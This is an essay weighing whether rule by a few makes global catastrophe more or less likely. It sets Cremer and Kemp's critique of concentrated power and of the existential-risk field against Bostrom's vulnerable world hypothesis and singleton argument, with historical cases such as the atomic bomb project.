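# Concentrated authority and catastrophic risk: does rule by a few make societies more or less likely to survive?

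## What concentrated authority means and how it could affect catastrophic risk

Authority is concentrated when one person or a small group can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot easily block those decisions or remove the people who make them. Dictatorships fit this definition, as do many armies and companies and a few offices within democracies. Scholars of catastrophic risk, who study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about whether concentrated authority makes a society more or less likely to survive.

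In the summer of 1942, a few American physicists were studying how to build a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the whole planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, told his superior, and the physicists rechecked their calculations and concluded that such a reaction could not sustain itself. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), wartime secrecy kept anyone outside the project from checking the result. Three years later, the project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert.

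People can read this episode in more than one way. The physicists took the worry seriously and correctly concluded that hot air loses energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. They also had reason to hurry, since a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster if Teller had been right. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere while the test team waited for the rain to stop. He was joking, and physicists already knew by then that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

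Ord is less comfortable. By 1954, scientists at the same laboratory knew far more about such reactions, yet the Castle Bravo test yielded about three times the 5 megatons they had predicted, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. He thinks a second team should have worked on the 1942 problem independently, and that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for everybody else that the checking was good enough.

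### Global catastrophe and existential risk

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage worldwide. Writers often set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field by two of its own researchers, give 10% as a typical figure. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call a 10% loss "global decimation" and reserve "global catastrophic" for a 25% loss. Both terms also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary, though only the 10% loss has a precedent.

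Others set a much lower threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The choice of threshold affects how much we can learn from history. A number of famines and epidemics have killed several million people, so researchers can compare them. Hardly any events have killed a tenth of humanity, so researchers who use that threshold have to rely on smaller disasters and hope that they resemble larger ones.

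An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom, whose papers gave the field its standard definitions, wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some authors treat existential risk as one part of global catastrophic risk, while others use the terms as synonyms. Separating them is more useful here because the "loss of prospects" part of the definition does not depend on how many people die.

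Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A regime that ruled the world badly and could never fall would qualify, even if it had come to power without killing anyone. A state of affairs that can no longer be reversed, such as the rule of one regime, is usually called lock-in. A powerful central authority might therefore become an existential catastrophe itself, though it might also prevent one.

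Cremer and Kemp object that "prospects" and "potential" depend on an unstated view about which futures are good. Bostrom's fuller definition ties humanity's potential to reaching the highest feasible level of technology. They point out that by this standard, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war next year. They would rather study extinction and mass death separately from the ethics of possible futures. If they are right, two people could agree on every fact about a world government that permanently halted dangerous research and still disagree about whether it had lowered existential risk or caused an existential catastrophe.

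### The four parts of risk

Specialists in disasters and climate split a risk into parts. The hazard is the source of harm, exposure is who and what lies in its way, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Disaster managers often add a society's "capacity" to cope with these three, as *An ontology for cross-sectoral crisis management* (2026) does. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, includes response risk, which is the harm that countermeasures may do. Analyzing the dispute over authority requires including response risk.

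Climate change shows how hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine. The hazard is warming, which Kemp and colleagues call extreme if it reaches 3 °C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100. For exposure, they consider people living where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C. About 30 million people do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast, and about 2 billion would by 2070 under a medium-high scenario for emissions and population growth. Many of the places that will get this hot are in states that are already fragile, which raises vulnerability. A cyclone that knocks out the power supply also raises vulnerability, because it leaves people without protection if a heat wave follows.

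Some governments might then respond by banning food exports, which would spread a shortage to their neighbours. Others might spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This could cool the planet, but it would also hide the underlying warming, which would arrive quickly if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped the flights for long enough. Climate scientists call this termination shock. Kemp and colleagues think the mid-range outcome with spraying may be better than the warming it offsets, but the worst outcome may be worse.

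The structure of authority can change each of these parts, and not always in the same direction. A central power can remove a hazard at the source by shutting down a weapons programme or a class of experiments, but it can also create one. Exposure depends partly on whether the people who decide know, or care, who lives downwind. Nearby residents had no say in the 1945 bomb test, and its planners overlooked people who lived close enough to be at risk, including a couple and their grandson near a canyon with high radiation, as the National Security Archive describes.

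Cremer and Kemp criticize most writing on existential risk for treating risk as hazard alone. If they are right, this biases the argument in favor of strong authority, because analysts look at the hazards it can suppress and overlook response risk, which includes much of the harm it may do. An analysis that corrects for this has to count both the abuses of an emergency government and the deaths that a slower or weaker government would have allowed.

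Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the outcomes of many such risks, perhaps all, depend on how well groups of people perform. They divide the work into prevention, response during the damage, and resilience, meaning survival and rebuilding. There is no reason to expect one way of making decisions to be best at all three stages. For example, leaders with the authority to evacuate a city quickly may have ignored engineers' warnings for ten years before the disaster.

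### Who can start, who can stop and who can remove

A hierarchy is a ranked structure in which those above command those below. The word does not distinguish between three powers that different people often hold: the power to start an action, the power to stop it, and the power to remove the people who decide.

The president of the United States alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress or a court. Cremer and Kemp repeat Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. Voters can remove a president at the next election and Congress can do so by impeachment, but removal takes months or years. The prospect of it may discipline a president who expects to face the voters again, but the process is too slow to stop a launch once the president has ordered it.

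The US Supreme Court has almost the opposite profile. It cannot act until somebody brings a case, but five of its nine judges can then stop a law that Congress has passed. Removing a judge takes an impeachment and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so in practice judges leave when they retire or die.

When a committee must be unanimous, every member has the power to stop a decision. When NASA prepared to bring back rocks from the moon, officials worried that lunar microbes might come with them, and a committee of several agencies set policy on quarantine. In theory, every regulatory agency concerned had to approve before the samples could go to scientists, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions. Any of them could hold up the release, and none could order it alone. The committee also concluded that the procedure for recovering the crew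 allowed a breach of containment, and its chairman, David Sencer, wrote a strongly worded letter to the head of NASA to get it corrected, according to the same history. The letter could work only if the head of NASA acted on it, whereas an agency could hold up the samples simply by withholding its approval.

In a chain of approvals, a project needs every reviewer's agreement, while under independent approvals any one reviewer can let it go ahead. Some economists call a chain of approvals a "hierarchy", which is confusing because its members need not have authority over one another. The lunar committee, for example, was a chain of approvals among agencies that did not answer to each other.

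Institutions are inclusive when most of the people affected by a decision have a real say in it and can remove the people who make it. Many countries meet only one of these conditions for some decisions. For example, a country can hold fair elections and still let one person decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### An organisation, a state, the world

Questions about concentrated authority arise within organisations, within states and between states, and the answers may differ at each level. Nathan and Hyams (2021) make a similar division in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, sorting the causes of good and bad governance into individual, organisational and societal ones.

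In the case of the atomic bomb, how concentrated authority was depends on the level examined. Inside the American programme a few people held it, which sometimes hurt the work. Lyman Briggs, who ran the committee in charge of uranium research, received a British report with crucial results on how to build a bomb and filed it away. His scientists did not see it for five months, until a physicist flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. The state around the programme was a democracy with regular elections, though its voters knew nothing of the project. At the international level, all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb, in Ord's account, and no one had the authority to tell them all to stop. In the terms above, that was a system of independent approvals for a technology that some of its inventors had feared might ignite the atmosphere.

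Evidence about one level of authority therefore does not automatically apply to another. A finding that small teams solve problems better when everyone speaks is some evidence about committees, less about parliaments, and very little about a world government. One especially large difference is that when a single state makes a terrible mistake, other states remain. Nazi Germany drove out ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would go on to win Nobel prizes, and refugee scientists helped the British and American programmes to excel. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would have no neighbours to take in its refugees or benefit from its errors. It would also have no rivals to race against, whereas many of those scientists began that work because they feared a German bomb.

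### The three positions

Few people in this dispute defend present arrangements, but they disagree about what should replace them. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 policymakers and other specialists in AI and biotechnology and found widespread doubt that existing policies would work. One UN official told them early in 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

Cremer and Kemp, among others, argue that rule by a few raises catastrophic risk because it suppresses warnings, leaves mistakes uncorrected and lets those who create the danger go unchecked. They favor giving the wider public a say in decisions about these risks, for instance through citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

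**Preventing some threats may require a central authority.** Bostrom argues that technology may one day let so many people cause mass destruction that only very strong policing and effective global governance could prevent it. On this view, today's divided world is itself a danger, because a single government or group that refuses to hold back can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

A third group draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and favours **polycentric governance**, government by many overlapping decision-making bodies that are formally independent of one another. The group accepts that some rules must bind everyone, but it wants many separate authorities to enforce them.

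These positions part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

- **Mistakes.** Every structure lets through some harmful projects and blocks some good ones. The dispute is over which structure makes which error more often, and how much that matters when one error could be final.
- **Warnings.** Somebody low down usually notices the problem early. Does the news reach a person who can act on it, and does that person want to hear it?
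- **Emergencies.** A single commander can act in minutes. Critics reply that speed matters less often than people suppose, and that emergency powers tend to stay after the emergency has gone.
- **The historical record.** Democracies and autocracies have both faced famines, disasters and pandemics, and unequal, top-down societies have collapsed. How much their structure had to do with it is harder to establish.
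- **Advanced AI.** One project under one authority would have no competitor to outrun. It would also give whoever ran it a power that others might never be able to take back.
- **Democratic remedies.** Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies may judge better than small groups of experts, or may only look fairer. Even a body that judges well changes little if the people in power can ignore it.

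## The case that concentrated authority raises the risk

The fullest statement of the view that rule by a few makes catastrophe likelier is *Democratising Risk*. When they wrote it in 2021, Cremer and Kemp worked at two centres for the study of existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They revised the paper as a book chapter in 2024. Most of it is about how scholars define and measure risk, but an argument about power runs through it and through Kemp's journalism. Neither author numbers the steps. In order, they go roughly like this:

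1. A few states, militaries and companies produce most of the hazards that could cause a global catastrophe.
2. The same organisations run the surveillance and security systems that governments offer as protection.
3. The people who lead them collect the gains from dangerous projects and escape much of the harm.
4. Secrecy and emergency powers stop everyone else from correcting them.
5. So concentrated authority raises the risk, and giving these organisations more power in the name of safety would probably raise it further.

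### Agents of doom

Kemp calls these organisations "agents of doom". In a 2021 BBC Future article, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power". CSER, his Cambridge centre, quoted that line when it announced the article. By 2025, after writing *Goliath's Curse*, a book about why societies collapse, he was calling the organisations "large, psychopathic corporations and groups", according to the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*.

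The numbered argument doesn't depend on leaders being psychopaths, though the word "psychopathic" could suggest that it does. Ordinary executives will also take too much risk if they keep the gains and can hide the dangers, so keeping psychopaths out of high office would not be enough to make an authority safe.

A few organisations plausibly produce most of the danger today. Individuals can't build hydrogen bombs, and one household's car makes no measurable difference to the climate. Biology is a harder case because pathogens copy themselves, so a small group might cause great harm. In 2020, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps. The attacker must have the idea, carry it out and test it, evade capture and scale it up, and failure at any step ends the attempt.

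An invented example shows how much this favours the strong. Suppose an attack takes five steps. A lone attacker with a one-in-ten chance at each step completes all five once in 100,000 attempts, while a state laboratory with a nine-in-ten chance succeeds 59% of the time. It would take about 59,000 lone attackers to equal one laboratory with the same intentions. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the powerful few are the greater threat, but that this could change if technology made the steps easier. If the lone attacker's chance at each step rose to one in two, 19 of them would match the laboratory. Bostrom's case for a central authority starts from the possibility that technology will make such attacks easier.

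Cremer and Kemp distrust surveillance because of who would run it. A government that watches its citizens for signs of home-made pathogens may also own the most dangerous laboratory in the country, and it has less reason to watch that laboratory. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. But agencies keep their successes secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a programme works.

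The claim that leaders escape the harm has the least support in the paper, and extinction would kill presidents and chief executives along with everyone else. But leaders can have bad incentives even if they would die too. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody and would otherwise make its director enormously rich. The director might accept that risk, since some mountaineers accept a higher risk of death for a smaller reward. The director's expected loss is a thousandth of one life, while humanity's is about 8 million lives. Each voter also risks only one life, however, so the director differs from a voter only in having more to gain. If the project promised everybody a cure for cancer, a majority might accept the risk as readily as the director.

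Cremer and Kemp support their claim that nobody can correct the powerful mainly with the example of American nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden war led the United States to give one person the power to launch them, an arrangement that the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". The government used the same fear to justify more military secrecy than before, which weakened public control and may have done little to stop the bomb from spreading. Cremer and Kemp see this as part of governments' wider habit of using crises to reassert their authority, which Kemp calls the "stomp reflex".

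### Three reasons for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp borrow their definition of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. It describes a procedure in which a large and varied group of people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for example by voting. A procedure can be more or less democratic in this sense.

They first argue that everyone should have a say in which risks to run, because everyone would suffer an extinction. Experts cannot settle this for the rest of us, because it depends on values, and experts disagree about those too. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and the most influential writing on existential risk relies on a narrow branch of it. This argument is about who has the right to choose and would hold even if the public chose badly, so it is not evidence that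 concentrated authority makes catastrophe more likely.

One argument against concentrated authority is that diverse groups judge better. Cremer and Kemp infer from this that democracies should make fewer mistakes "in the long run". They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied problem-solvers beat individually better ones, and Landemore's extension of it to democracies. But making fewer mistakes in the long run may not protect a society when a single mistake could be final.

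Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to block extreme measures. They worry about reasoning that multiplies the number of people who might one day live by the chance of saving them. If there could be 10^16 future people, one of the lower estimates they quote, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation. Someone who relied only on this arithmetic could justify killing a billion people to achieve it. Cremer and Kemp think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would agree, partly because those citizens might be among the dead.

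The authors announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and the post received more than 300 comments. Several people replied that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had warned against this kind of fanaticism from the start. Another pointed out that any cause involving large enough numbers has the same problem. For example, someone could also use the suffering of billions of farm animals every year to excuse violence.

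Cremer and Kemp argue that voters restrain governments in practice. They cite research that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that giving women the vote made violent conflict even less likely. They also cite surveys that find little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, though they admit that such surveys are hard to interpret. Citizens are often criticized as far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, which Cremer and Kemp take as evidence that the public does care about catastrophe. Such caution can also backfire, since a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

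The pandemic doesn't fit their argument well. One commenter noted that the lockdowns confined whole populations to their homes, sometimes under emergency powers that courts later found illegal, and were often extremely popular. They may well have been the right policy, but they show that the public can support extreme measures.

Some risks also fall on future generations, who cannot vote. A reader of the post in which Cremer and Kemp announced the paper complained that they never discuss how to include these generations. Today's voters have a strong self-interested reason to avoid a nuclear war next year, but a much weaker one to avoid a disaster in 2150.

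### A small field with a few rich funders

Cremer and Kemp make the same criticism of the study of existential risk. They again use Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Much of its money comes from a handful of people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute when it began. He also sat on the advisory board of Kemp's centre, which the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded.

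This matters more because policymakers listen to these scholars. The UN Secretary-General has used the term "existential risks" in a report on the organisation's future, and Boris Johnson cited Toby Ord when Johnson was prime minister. A think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes the field's advice to the British government.

Cremer and Kemp think the group's narrowness affects its advice. In *The Precipice*, Ord rates AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into making it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. The field is often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspect the difference arises because advanced AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the future that many of these scholars hope for. Their suspicion is hard to confirm, since someone could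 also favour safety research because a halt looks impossible.

Cremer and Kemp's experience of publishing the paper became part of the case. The published version was the 28th, written after comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. According to Cremer and Kemp, some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because these reviewers feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

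Funders responded quickly. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to pay for more critical work, and other grant-makers wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone. Cremer later said she had seen no convincing evidence that Open Philanthropy would retaliate, and that her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. If her account is right, scholars were trying to silence their colleagues to please a funder who had not asked them to, and a large funder could suppress criticism without threatening anyone. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one side and concerns people she chose not to name. The paper was also published.

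The post also called for protection for whistle-blowers, open funding decisions and the break-up of large funding bodies. Less than a year later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Cremer returned to the subject in a later article. In the Forum discussion under Griffes's *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), one reader found "very legitimate concerns" in it. If more people had been deciding whether to take Bankman-Fried's money, someone could plausibly have refused it or raised the alarm, but there is no way to test this.

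### Did they misstate Bostrom's view?

Bostrom's case for strong policing and global governance rests on his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that without them, continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he argues for "extreme, ubiquitous surveillance". Critics on the Forum called this uncharitable. Bostrom describes what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true, and says he does not know whether it is. He also discusses the dangers at length. Despots could use such surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

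Cremer replied that what matters is who reads the work and how they interpret it. Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, presented it in a TED talk, and ended a magazine article by telling influential readers that big changes in policing or global governance "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". The 2024 chapter keeps the disputed sentence and defends it in a note along the same lines.

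The critics are right about what Bostrom wrote, and the sentence should have included his condition. Cremer's reply addresses a different issue, how an ambitious government might use his work, and she gave no example of a government doing so. But the condition is less reassuring than it looks, because Bostrom wrote in the same box that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before the dangerous invention did. Governments would then have to build it without knowing whether the hypothesis was true, and people would live with the dangers of surveillance even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

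### Does democracy suit research and charity?

One critic on the Forum, who had written a doctoral thesis on democratic theory, asked whether Cremer and Kemp would replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with a citizens' assembly, since the panel's authors are not a cross-section of humanity either. Cremer answered that they had never proposed replacing experts, and that the climate assemblies many countries now hold do not try to replace them. The critic also thought their argument implied that donors should give all their money to governments. Cremer denied this too, because elected government is only one form of democracy.

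A harder objection from the same critic is that independent central banks seem to produce better results than elected politicians would, although nobody votes for the bankers. Another is that many of the theoretical results in favour of large groups depend on the assumption that voters' errors are not systematic. If most people lean the same wrong way on a question, adding more of them does not cancel the error. Majorities have also held terrible views about slavery, women and animals when a small, unrepresentative group of reformers was right. Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on a single unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which view is right, but they do not claim that a view is true because it is representative.

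A commenter who had defended the paper through much of the discussion raised what I think is the best practical objection, that donors who needed a consensus could hardly ever fund long shots or neglected causes. A cause is usually neglected because most people do not yet care about it. The objection applies to some of Cremer and Kemp's proposals more than to others. Breaking up large funders would give an unusual idea more chances to find a backer, whereas putting every grant to a vote would give it fewer. Their proposal to send policies through deliberative assemblies and wait for citizens' approval is easier to defend, because a policy, unlike most research grants, binds people who never agreed to it.

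### What the evidence would have to show

Data can't refute the claim that the future is everyone's concern, but the rest of the argument is at least partly empirical. Researchers can count warheads, emissions and high-risk laboratories, though they would have to recount as technology gets cheaper. If leaders take risks because they escape the harm, leaders who share it should be more careful. If secrecy prevents correction, warnings should reach the people in charge less often in closed organisations than in open ones. If inclusive bodies judge better, they should do better than small groups of experts in fair tests, and democracies should lose fewer lives than equally rich autocracies in disasters of the same size.

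Even if all these predictions came true, the argument would have a gap, since competition may be what makes dangerous organisations dangerous. Cremer and Kemp doubt the theory that states will almost certainly build any technology that gives a large strategic advantage because a rival might build it first. They point out that early factory owners chose steam engines over more reliable and efficient water mills because steam let them set up in cities full of desperate workers. They also think that states can agree to stop. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against the hostile use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

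That convention needed no world government, but it is a weak test because it is unclear how much military advantage anyone gave up. One commenter on the Forum could not see why the United States, China and Russia would all abandon a far more valuable technology without some form of global governance, which Cremer and Kemp distrust. If competition among the powerful drives dangerous projects, dividing power among more actors could speed up those projects. Bostrom could then accept nearly every premise in the argument and still conclude that the world needs a stronger central authority.

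## The case for a central authority over global threats

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained why people who all prefer peace may still fight. Two rivals would be better off if both disarmed, but whoever disarms first can't be sure the other will follow. So both stay armed, and each sees the other's weapons as a reason to get more. Hobbes concluded that agreements are worth little until a common power can punish whoever breaks them. He knew that an unchecked ruler might persecute the innocent. But as Mittiga (2021) recounts in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Hobbes thought "perpetual war of every man against his neighbour" was much worse.

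Hobbes did not extend his argument for a common authority to a world government. He observed that kings point weapons at one another, but that their subjects can still farm and trade behind their borders. Borders give much less protection against hydrogen bombs, so his argument applies to states more strongly now than it did in 1651.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

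He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, requiring only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

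Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If he had convinced President Roosevelt, the government might have closed every physics department, and the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. With so many people able to publish the answer, one of them probably would have, even if nearly all thought it unwise. Bostrom and two colleagues call this pattern the unilateralist's curse.

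In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In his pessimistic version, societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

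- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

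By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction. He thinks even people who hate surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

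### Which dangers need which remedy

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what goes wrong, and the remedies differ.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What could stabilise it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | One person or a small group can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country, plus global governance if any country refuses |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | States or other powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | Global governance |
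| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | Global governance, with heavier policing only where the harm is hard to see |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden fatal flaw | More caution and study beforehand |

The danger from weapons that individuals can make depends on how easy they are to make as well as how much they destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Police everywhere would have to stop every attempt. A country that refused to watch its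 citizens closely, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others, and somebody would have to make it comply.

Policing at home does not restrain a state that wants to strike first. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track and missiles easy to destroy on the ground, neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, and each would have had a strong reason to attack first. Bostrom thinks more domestic control could even make such conflicts worse, since history's bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. A world authority could order all states to disarm and use its own inspectors to check, or it could keep some nuclear weapons in case any state cheated.

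The wartime worry about igniting the atmosphere could belong in either of two rows of the table. If the physicists had found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom treats that as a problem of rivalry, which a common authority could solve. In a pure accident, the people in charge would go ahead even without rivals because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks, a mistake a world government could make as easily as anyone else.

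### Why milder measures might not be enough

Bostrom rejects halting all invention because he thinks that would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but expects this mostly to gain time. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying.

Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one person in a million wants mass destruction, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take thousands of them to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, or just one. Getting from 8,000 down to one takes about 13 halvings. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of those 13 steps, each halving removes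 about a thirteenth of the risk, or 8%.

The remaining option is surveillance, which Bostrom illustrates with a deliberately Orwellian example. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can dispatch a drone or ask the wearer to explain. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output.

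### The argument from timing

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the authority if the world waited until a black ball appeared. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they lived under the threat of annihilation, and their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Getting rid of most of them would have made everyone safer and could have saved over ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

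International agreements are slow because people have to explain why they are needed, negotiate terms, persuade reluctant countries and set up institutions. By the time one country agrees, another may have changed its mind. A universal surveillance system would also take many years to build. The danger could arrive much faster. If a university laboratory published a result one week and a blogger explained the next how anyone could use it to kill millions, governments would have hours or days to respond.

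Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. His argument also sets no obvious limit on how much authority governments should have. Because it applies to dangers nobody has seen yet, someone can always imagine an invention that would require more.

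### A single authority at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, argued that a singleton could solve the problems that global threats pose. A singleton has one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory.

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced, so it need not give authority to only a few people. In a world republic, voters might dismiss the leaders every few years while the republic itself remained supreme.

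A good singleton could prevent arms races and stop one group from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. Bostrom notes that if it turned out badly, its subjects would have nowhere to flee, no rival state could overtake it or intervene, and reformers could not point to a better example in a neighbouring country. Because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and regional alliances, he thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and it might then last forever.

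Bostrom repeats the warning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he writes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build such a government. He leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He claims only that it provides a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason grows roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability.

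The powers that follow from Bostrom's argument are also narrower than those of Hobbes's sovereign. A world authority would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and manage the worst global commons problems, but it would not need to run schools or set most taxes. However, Bostrom does not require it to be democratic, or even fully legitimate. One superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may synthesise DNA.

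### The environmental version

Some environmental writers had made a case for strong government decades earlier. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that people would willingly make the sacrifices that later generations needed. He thought humanity might survive only under governments that could command more obedience than a democracy can, and he accepted this with regret. The political scientist William Ophuls took his argument from Hobbes in a 1973 essay, "Leviathan or Oblivion?". He later predicted that a society living within ecological limits would be less democratic, with power held by people competent to use it.

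The political theorist Ross Mittiga asks when, if ever, authoritarian rule could be legitimate, though he does not endorse it. He distinguishes "foundational" legitimacy, which a government has if it can keep its people safe now and in the future, from "contingent" legitimacy, which depends on using power in ways people find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. A government can normally have both kinds. When it cannot, Mittiga gives priority to safety, and he notes that even liberal democracies restricted movement during the pandemic. He fears that climate change will force the same choice, because referendums and protests in democracies have already defeated modest carbon taxes. He presents this as a warning to act before an emergency arises that only authoritarian power can solve.

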